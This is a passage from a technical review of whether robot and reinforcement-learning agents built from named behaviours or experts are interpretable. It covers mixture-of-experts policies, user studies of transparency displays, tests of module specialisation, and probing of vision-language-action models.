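The router and the experts learned together by reinforcement learning, using SAC with an ordinary value network. Penalties during training discouraged the router from relying on only a few experts.

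Vincze and colleagues tested SMoSE on six tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In five, a body has to walk, hop, run or swim forward, and in the sixth, an arm has to reach a target. They trained ten agents per task for a million steps each and tested each one on 100 episodes. The table gives average reward, where higher is better. The small SAC network has about as many parameters as SMoSE uses for one decision, and the large one has around 70,000.

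| Task | SMoSE | Best earlier readable policy | Small SAC network | Large SAC network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4,224 | 1,090 | 2,967 | 4,358 | 3,362 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 2,005 | 3,076 | 2,636 | 2,312 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 2,211 | 4,163 | 5,255 | 2,327 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,310 | 6,389 | 7,214 | 11,810 | 2,308 |
| Reacher (arm) | −5.5 | −58.5 | −4.8 | −3.8 | −6.6 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 280 | 59 | 69 | 93 |

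SMoSE beat the earlier readable policies and PPO on every task except swimming. The small SAC network did better than SMoSE on four of the six tasks, and the large one on five, sometimes by a wide margin. Readability therefore reduced performance, though only modestly on the walker and the hopper. All the agents trained with SAC did worse than PPO at swimming, so the training algorithm may partly explain SMoSE's result there.

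The comparison with earlier readable policies is less certain than it looks in the table. Vincze and colleagues estimated the earlier policies' scores from graphs in other papers. The earlier scores for the hopper and the ant come from policies by Akrour and colleagues, who trained their ant in a different physics simulator.

The arm is the easiest agent to read. It has two joints, and its formulas depend almost entirely on the target's coordinates, x and y, and on how far the fingertip is from the target in each direction, Δx and Δy. Positive Δy means that the fingertip is above the target. Leaving out very small weights, the formulas for Expert 8 are

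S₈ ≈ −2.6y + 10.3Δy

torque on joint 1 ≈ 3.6x − 2.2Δx

torque on joint 2 ≈ 4.4Δy

If the target is at x = 0.10, y = −0.10, with Δx = −0.05 and Δy = 0.15, Expert 8 scores 0.26 + 1.55 ≈ 1.81. The runner-up, Expert 2, scores S₂ ≈ −3.5y + 8.3Δy ≈ 1.60, so Expert 8 takes control and applies torques of 0.47 and 0.66.

The formulas also show when the choice would change. Subtracting one score from the other gives

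S₈ − S₂ ≈ 0.9y + 2.0Δy

With the target at the same height, Expert 2 takes over when Δy falls below about 0.045. An engineer with a neural arbiter could find this boundary by trial and error, but here it follows from a line of algebra. An observer could also tell from the difference between the two scores that a switch was close.

The formulas show exactly why the router chose Expert 8 and how Expert 8 calculated its action, but the purpose of the action is less clear from them. Vincze and colleagues interpret the second torque as moving the joint away from the target vertically. But the same torque raises the fingertip when the last segment of the arm points right and lowers it when the segment points left, and the formula has no substantial term for the arm's angles. Expert 3 mostly moves the arm away from the target. They suggest that it is building momentum for later steps, which is plausible,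 but they don't test this.

Even specialists can misread simple formulas. In the paper, the formula for Expert 2's second torque has weights of +3.0 and −3.4, but the chart of learned weights shows −3.0 and +3.4. The written explanation follows the formula.

The formulas also get much harder to read as the body becomes more complex. The walker has 17 sensor readings and six torques. Even after Vincze and colleagues left out the small weights, the score for one of the walker's experts has nine terms, and the formula for one of that expert's torques has another five. They chose eight experts as a compromise between reward and readability. Using 32 raised the hopper's reward from 2,816 to 3,329 and the half-cheetah's from 7,310 to 7,970, but gave a reader four times as many formulas to study.

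To make the router easier to follow, they also trained a small decision tree for each expert to predict whether the router would choose it. The trees for the arm make each prediction with at most three tests. But the trees only approximate the router, so two of them can assign the same state to different experts.

SMoSE's forerunner was the mixture of experts that Akrour and colleagues designed, in which each expert consists of an example state and an action. The robot compares its current state with the examples and gives more weight to the actions of those that are closer. Each weight is

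ψₖ = wₖ / (w₁ + … + w_K + 1)

where wₖ grows as the current state gets closer to example k. The 1 in the denominator belongs to a default action of zero. If two examples have w values of 8 and 1, their actions get weights of 0.8 and 0.1, and the default gets the remaining 0.1. If the state is unlike any example and both values are 0.01, the default gets about 98%. A person can therefore tell when the robot is in unfamiliar territory, which an arbiter whose weights always add up to 1 does not show.

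The examples are states from the robot's own training runs, so a person can view each one as a posture the robot actually took. When Akrour and colleagues let the algorithm adjust the examples freely, the policies became much harder to interpret. A four-legged robot with 28 state variables could walk with as few as ten examples. The method measures similarity by the straight-line distance between lists of numbers, and Akrour and colleagues left more complex inputs, such as camera images, to future work.

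Both systems learn the experts and the rule for combining them at the same time, so their results show that readable structure can work, but not whether staged training makes an agent more readable. The experts also have no assigned jobs. A person who wants to know what the arm is doing sees only the label "Expert 8" and has to work out its meaning from the formulas. The cup robot's trace gives the name of a task but no readable formula.

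*SkillTree* (2024) comes closer to combining the two. Decision trees usually work poorly for robots with many continuous motor commands, so its tree chooses among skills instead. A person can then read how the agent chooses a skill, but still needs another way to find out what each skill does.

### What people learn from a live display

The clearest evidence that people benefit from seeing the active behaviour comes from a robot whose plan was written by hand rather than learned. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) used a small tracked robot that searched an area for people. Its plan had six drives, in order of priority: sleeping, protecting the motors, looking ahead while moving, detecting a human, emergency avoidance and roaming. Sensor conditions triggered each drive, and a higher-priority drive could interrupt a lower one. A screen showed the names of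 the drives and highlighted the active ones as the robot moved.

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, about half of them with the display beside it. In the second, 55 adults watched the robot in person at a science centre for at least three minutes, and the researchers turned the display on for some periods and off for others. Afterwards, participants described what the robot was doing and why. One researcher, who did not know which group each person was in, scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 6.

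| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, video | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Accuracy, in person | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Reported understanding the robot's aim, video | 68% | 74% |
| Reported understanding the robot's aim, in person | 50% | 89% |

The improvement in accuracy was large and statistically significant both times. But the display contained some of the answers. A person who saw "Detect Human" light up could say that the robot was looking for people without understanding how it chose between drives. The labels were also accurate because the designers had written the drives themselves. Designers who train behaviours instead cannot assume that their labels will be accurate.

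Even with the display, participants scored little more than half marks on average. One participant with a science or technology degree thought the robot might be about to throw something into a bucket. The display highlighted the sleep drive whenever the robot stood still with its lights off, but only one person who saw the video with the display gave the sleep drive as the reason it stopped. Part of the problem was that most people thought the question was about shorter pauses.

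In the in-person experiment, the people who saw the display were also eight years younger on average than those who did not, and more of them had technical degrees, which could have affected the result. The video groups were better matched and showed almost the same gain, so these differences probably explain little of it. No one in either experiment was asked to predict what the robot would do next.

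### Studies of learned hierarchies

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat this experiment with a staged robot and a learned arbiter. The closest is *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026), in which a robot takes part in group conversations. Its hierarchical network decides in steps. In one version, it first chooses whether to address one person or the whole group, then whether to start a topic or respond, and finally what kind of remark to make. A flat network chooses the whole combination at once. Both networks learned from recorded conversations, without learning each behaviour separately, and their accuracy did not differ significantly.

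Nigro and colleagues fitted decision trees to both networks and used the trees to explain the robot's choices. Twenty people each compared the hierarchical and flat explanations on four video clips. They preferred the hierarchical explanation in 45 of the 80 comparisons and the flat one in 23, and accepted both or neither in the other 12. On a standard questionnaire, the average satisfaction score was 3.59 for the hierarchical explanations and 3.34 for the flat ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

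The explanations did not help people predict the robot's behaviour. In one task, participants watched a clip that stopped just before the robot spoke, read an explanation with the answer hidden, and guessed whom the robot would address and how. They did about as well with either kind of explanation as with none. Each person saw only two clips with each kind, which gave 40 guesses per kind, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task was hard because several remarks were often reasonable. Still, people can like an explanation that does not improve their predictions, so their preference alone is not enough to judge transparency.

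Other recent studies measure something different. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), participants watched agents trained with hierarchical or flat rewards and rated how well each followed a written specification. These ratings do not show whether participants understood how the agents worked. *ReShap* (2026) gave 50 people a decision tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to work out what it would do in a given situation. This tests whether people can follow a readable rule, but the agent has no hierarchy.

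*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) did find that explanations improved prediction. The explanations listed which tasks a team of agents could do next, or which unmet conditions had stopped a task from happening. With them, people answered more questions about the team's behaviour correctly than they did with simpler explanations that left out how the agents affected one another. For the cup robot, a comparable display would show the behaviour in control, the behaviours that could take over next, and the conditions that would trigger them.

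## Do the named behaviours really explain what the agent does?

A name is a good guide to what a frozen behaviour does on its own task. It is a weaker guide to what the behaviour does in the full task, and it reveals little about why the arbiter chose it. The case for calling staged agents transparent has four premises:

1. Each behaviour does what its name describes.
2. It still does so in the full task.
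3. The arbiter's weights show which behaviours caused an action.
4. The parts are few enough for a person to follow.

If any of these fails, the activation trace may be a correct record of the weights and still give a person the wrong explanation.

### Does each behaviour do what its name describes?

Staged training is strongest on this premise, because each behaviour has its own task where an engineer can test it. A badly designed reward can still produce a behaviour that doesn't match its name. In an early version of MIND's avoidance lesson, the best robots stood still, but this was obvious to anyone who watched them.

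Separate modules don't automatically learn different functions. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) distinguishes structural modularity, where neurons belong to separate groups, from functional modularity, where the groups do different things. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) tested whether structural modularity leads to functional modularity. They generated artificial data with R rules, each of which combined the input numbers differently, and trained networks with R modules. Ideally, each module would learn a different rule.

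They measured two kinds of failure. Collapse means that some modules go unused. If p(m) is module m's share of the total activation, the worst-case measure is

C = 1 − R · minₘ p(m)

This is 0 when all the modules are equally active and 1 when at least one is never active. Poor specialisation means that the active module is a poor guide to the rule in use:

S = 1 − I(m; r) / log R

Here I(m; r) is the mutual information, which measures how much you can tell about the rule from the active module. S is 0 for perfect specialisation and 1 when modules and rules are unrelated. Suppose there are four equally common rules. Two modules handle one rule each, a third handles the other two, and the fourth does nothing. Then C is 1. The mutual information is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, so S is 0.25. S is above 0 because seeing the third module active doesn't tell you which of its two rules applies.

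Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on between 2 and 32 rules. Modules trained end to end specialised better than chance but far from perfectly, and both collapse and poor specialisation got worse as the number of rules grew. Showing the arbiter only the rule's label, without the distracting numbers, helped slightly. A system in which the researchers fixed the correct module for each rule usually gave the best results, and it learned faster.

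That system resembles the first stage of staged training, where a person decides which task each behaviour is trained on, so the result supports training behaviours separately. But the data divided cleanly into known rules, with exactly one module for each, and a robot's errand may not divide that way.

*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for the difficulty. In the simple networks it analyses, a module fails to specialise if it receives any information from outside its own part of the task. By this account, Dorigo and Colombetti's light-following module had an advantage because it could ignore noises.

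A module's name may not describe what it does if the module wasn't trained separately. Neural module networks, for example, answer questions about images or text by running a series of modules with names such as "find" and "relocate". The modules learn only from the final answer, so the "find" module may not learn to locate what the question mentions. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) therefore proposes checking whether each module's own output is correct.

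According to *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review, this check showed that the modules often did not do their intended jobs. Restricting the modules' design or supervising their outputs helped, but restricted modules can learn less, and supervision requires extra labelled data. In staged training, each behaviour's separate reward provides similar supervision, but somebody has to design that reward.

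A single module can also take over the whole task, as happened in MIND's hierarchy without a curriculum. Freezing a module's parameters limits this, since a frozen avoidance behaviour cannot learn to fetch cups. The arbiter may still overuse one behaviour, but the trace would show it.

### Does the name still fit in the full task?

Freezing a behaviour preserves its parameters, but the behaviour may have a different effect in new conditions. The cup robot hit the chair while using its avoidance behaviour when it was moving faster than in training, so the name "avoiding" described the behaviour's purpose rather than its effect.

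An agent can also use a behaviour for a purpose its name doesn't suggest. In Hu and colleagues' team of humanoids, the first robot to reach the box used its squatting behaviour to stay steady while it waited for the other. Someone who saw only the label "squatting" would not know that the robot was waiting.

Engineers can check for both problems by restarting the behaviour from states in which the arbiter chose it and scoring it on its original task. Results vary between agents. Nouri and colleagues' behaviours did almost as well in a chain as alone, but Tidd's behaviours with random starting positions did well on single obstacles and almost always failed in sequence.

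Joint training creates a harder problem because it changes the behaviours. Yang and colleagues plotted their eight experts' actions after joint training alongside those of the original trotting and fall-recovery policies, on a map that places similar actions close together. The experts had moved away from both policies and from one another, with little overlap, so the original names no longer fitted. The analysis used a single training run, although they say other runs produced similar specialisation.

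The change can be milder. When Whiteson and colleagues let their interception behaviour keep learning, the agent took a slower route to the ball but still intercepted it. Engineers can also retest and rename behaviours after joint training. Still, letting behaviours keep learning involves a trade-off, because it often improved the robot-soccer teams' play but makes the original names less reliable.

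Names that researchers assign after training need particular care. *Semantically Structured Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Robotic Manipulation* (2026) averages how active each expert is during each named skill. Activation patterns differed between skills but were similar for related ones. The paper calls this qualitative evidence, which is fair because an expert can be active during a skill without being responsible for it.

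Large language models have the same problem. Many contain experts and a router, which learn together and process text one token at a time. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) found that the router sends similar internal representations to similar experts, but the resulting patterns are hard for people to interpret. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models relied mainly on the same small group of experts in every subject tested.

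*RouterInterp* (2026) points out that text covers many more specific topics than a model has experts, so one expert may have to handle several unrelated topics. But *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts have precise jobs, such as joining fragments of words, and that researchers can label them. None of these experts was trained on a separate task, so the dispute is about labels that researchers assigned afterwards and is not direct evidence against staged training.

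### Do the arbiter's weights show what caused the action?

When an agent selects one behaviour at a time, the behaviour in control produced the action. Blending makes the cause less clear. Suppose two behaviours propose steering commands c₁ and c₂, and the arbiter gives them weights w and 1 − w:

a = wc₁ + (1 − w)c₂

Without the first behaviour, the command would be c₂. The first behaviour therefore changes it by

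a − c₂ = w(c₁ − c₂)

How much a behaviour changes the steering depends on its weight, w, and on how far its command differs from the other behaviour's. If w is 0.9 for the first behaviour and the two commands are 0.50 and 0.52, the first behaviour changes the steering by only −0.018. If w is 0.3 and the commands are −0.8 and +0.8, it changes the steering by −0.48. A trace that records only weights would make the first behaviour look dominant in the first case and minor in the second.

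The blended action may also match none of the named behaviours, as when hard left and hard right average to straight ahead. When the agent averages commands, recording each behaviour's command as well as its weight solves most of this problem. This doesn't help with Yang and colleagues' robot, because it averages the parameters of its eight experts instead. The resulting policy differed from all eight.

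Even when the arbiter selects one behaviour at a time, the trace shows which behaviour acted but not why the arbiter chose it. The HyperCombinator, an agent from Wabartha and Pineau's *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies* (2024), is an example. At each step it selects one of a fixed number of linear formulas. A person can read every formula, but the arbiter is a neural network with three layers of 1,024 units. Wabartha and Pineau list six properties that a readable policy should have, and acknowledge that their agent lacks two of them: a readable choice of formula, and an account of how each input affects success at the task.

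A sensor reading with zero weight in the active formula can therefore still determine the action, because it made the arbiter choose that formula. In the cup robot, the distance to a chair might be absent from the approach behaviour's formula but determine whether that behaviour is in control. An arbiter may also choose a behaviour for a bad reason. For example, Borkenhagen's arbiter relied on value estimates whose range had shifted between rooms.

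Engineers can still investigate an opaque arbiter by varying its inputs, or use one with a readable formula, as in SMoSE.

### Are the parts few enough to follow?

Limiting the number of parts need not reduce performance much. Wabartha and Pineau tested the HyperCombinator on simulated control tasks and averaged the results after leaving out the highest and lowest quarters. The HyperCombinator scored 0.81 with eight formulas and 0.85 with 64, while an ordinary network trained with the same algorithm scored 0.87.

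But a person may have a lot to follow even when an agent has few behaviours. SkillBlender needs 38 weights to blend two behaviours. Tessler and colleagues' Minecraft agent had four named skills, but by the end of training about 80% of its choices were primitive actions. A record of those choices would mostly list single moves, and a person would have to work out their purpose. A summary would be shorter, but it might leave out the weight or move that mattered.

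### Testing a name by intervention

A behaviour's name implies how the agent will act, so engineers can test the name by changing the behaviour and watching what happens. The table applies three such tests to the cup robot's avoidance behaviour.

| Test | What the name predicts | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the behaviour | More collisions among obstacles, but no change in an empty room | The robot can't reach the cup in an empty room |
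| Keep it in control throughout | The robot avoids obstacles but doesn't fetch the cup | The robot fetches the cup |
| Replace it with a hand-written avoidance program | About the same success on the errand | Success falls sharply, even though the program avoids obstacles well |

These tests can miss a behaviour's role if another behaviour compensates for its absence. Even a good replacement could fail if the arbiter has adapted to how the old behaviour acted. Hoeller and colleagues' navigation policy worked only with the behaviours it had trained with. Engineers should also write down their predictions before testing, because almost any change in a robot's movement can be made to fit a behaviour's name afterwards.

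In *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts*, Shen, Ma and colleagues (2026) had one expert at a time control a real robot arm. The five experts and the gate that chose between them learned together from demonstrations. Plots of the gate's choices suggested that each expert handled certain phases of a task. Expert 0, for example, was most active when the gripper moved into position at the start and withdrew at the end.

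Expert 0 can do more than move the gripper. On its own, it rearranged cups in 50% of attempts, folded a towel in 50% and pushed objects into place in 70%. Across these three tasks, the five experts, each used alone, had success rates of 47% to 70%, compared with 87% for the full system. Shen and colleagues conclude that each expert is better at some phases than others, which is plausible, but they measured only whole tasks. The results show that the phase labels describe when the system uses an expert better than they describe what that expert can do. The experts also shared about three-quarters of the action network's convolutional layers, so they were never fully separate policies.

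The same study suggests that choosing names in advance can reduce performance. When the researchers assigned experts to categories of task, the arm succeeded in 70% of 90 attempts, compared with 86% when the experts divided the work themselves. This is limited evidence against staged training, because the categories covered whole tasks rather than simple behaviours such as reaching and grasping.

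In *MoE-Loco*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed a more gradual intervention for a four-legged robot with six jointly trained experts. They multiplied each expert's weight by an adjustable number, so 0 disables the expert and a larger number strengthens it. They used this to compose new gaits and argued that each expert's role can be identified and manipulated. A new gait shows that an expert affects movement, but to confirm the expert's role, engineers would have to predict the gait before changing the weight.

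Kuang and colleagues tested a staged agent without its walking or reaching behaviour. But they measured the package's final distance from its goal, which doesn't show whether each behaviour contributed what its name suggests.

### Examining an end-to-end policy after training

Engineers can study an end-to-end policy even though it has no named parts. One method is to distil it into something readable, such as a decision tree, a short program or a symbolic formula. They then need to measure both how closely the result matches the original policy (fidelity) and how well it does the task (performance).

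High fidelity at each step may not be enough, because small differences accumulate over a long task, as Akrour and colleagues point out. If a tree chooses the same action as the policy 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that the two agree throughout a 100-step task is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Vincze and colleagues cite two further problems. "Soft" decision trees, which blend their branches, are easier to train, but converting them into readable trees can greatly reduce performance. An approximate explanation can also lead people to believe that an agent acts for the right reasons when it does not. A distilled tree is still useful if engineers run it as the controller, because its rules then explain exactly the actions it chooses.

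Other methods examine the policy's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it runs. A linear probe is a simple formula trained to predict something, such as an object's position, from these activations. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations from a few active features, and researchers hope that people can name each one.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed selected units inside vision-language-action models to alter behaviour such as speed and lifting height without retraining. They did this in simulation and on a real robot arm. They acknowledge that such methods still fall far short of classical robotics, where engineers have explicit models of motion and control. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses features chosen in advance, so it can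 check them against known values instead of naming them after looking at examples.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five vision-language-action models and one model without language in more than 420,000 runs. Their results show that information found inside a policy may not explain its actions. Linear probes could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, but most of the models relied on the instruction mainly when the scene left the goal unclear. When told not to do a task, one model, π₀.₅, did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

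A sparse autoencoder can also reconstruct activations accurately without preserving the robot's performance. π₀.₅ plans 50 movements at a time, with separate activations for each. Grant and colleagues averaged the activations over these movements, rebuilt them with a sparse autoencoder and put the result back into the model. The autoencoder captured more than 95% of the variation in its input, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. In a related comparison, rebuilding the activations for each movement separately gave a success rate of 81%. Some of the other models worked as well or better with averaging, and in others, reinserting the activations differently removed the sharp drop.

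Single features were also often a poor guide to behaviour. Disabling one had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, probably because several features carried the same information. But in two of the models, disabling a single feature often reduced the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. Either result makes it hard to assign a feature one clear function.

Grant and colleagues also replaced activations during one task with activations recorded during another. In simulation, π₀.₅ followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of the comparisons that were not close to a tie. On a real arm, the replacement made the robot do the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs for one pair of tasks, and in 18 of 26 when they swapped the two tasks. Without the replacement, the robot never did the recorded task. When they moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the object's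 old position in all 50 runs.

They conclude that such models learn movements tied to fixed positions, which could explain why small changes in a scene make them fail. The evidence for that explanation is less direct than it looks, because the replacement was made in the last two of the 18 layers that generate π₀.₅'s movements and may have largely replayed the recorded movement. Without the replacement, the arm went to the object's new position, which shows that the policy could use visual input.

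The experiments did find a useful division of labour. In SmolVLA, a smaller model, replacing activations in the part that generates movement often sent the robot to the wrong place, while replacing them in the part that processes images and language usually made it stall. In four of the five models, editing the image-and-language part could restore the goal when the instruction was missing. End-to-end training can therefore produce parts with different roles, but researchers have to discover and test those roles.

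### Comparing the two approaches on the same measure

Wabartha and Pineau make a nearly direct comparison by counting linear formulas. An ordinary network with a common type of unit also applies a linear formula to each input, but the formula differs between regions of inputs. In 1,000 steps, even a small ordinary network used about 950 different formulas, while the HyperCombinator could use at most eight or 64, depending on the version.

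This count favours the HyperCombinator's design because it includes the readable formulas but leaves out the arbiter, the large network that chooses among them. It also omits anything engineers could learn from the ordinary network by probing or distillation. The HyperCombinator learned its formulas and arbiter together, without named tasks, so the comparison tests modular structure, not staged training.

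Nigro and colleagues' prediction test is closer to what people need. It showed no clear difference between hierarchical and flat networks, but neither kind had learned separate behaviours first.

Researchers could test this directly by training a staged agent and an end-to-end policy to similar performance on the same task. Engineers would get the staged agent's activation trace and the best available probes or distilled rules for the end-to-end policy. They would then predict what each agent does when a chair moves or a sensor fails, and the researchers would score both sets of predictions the same way.
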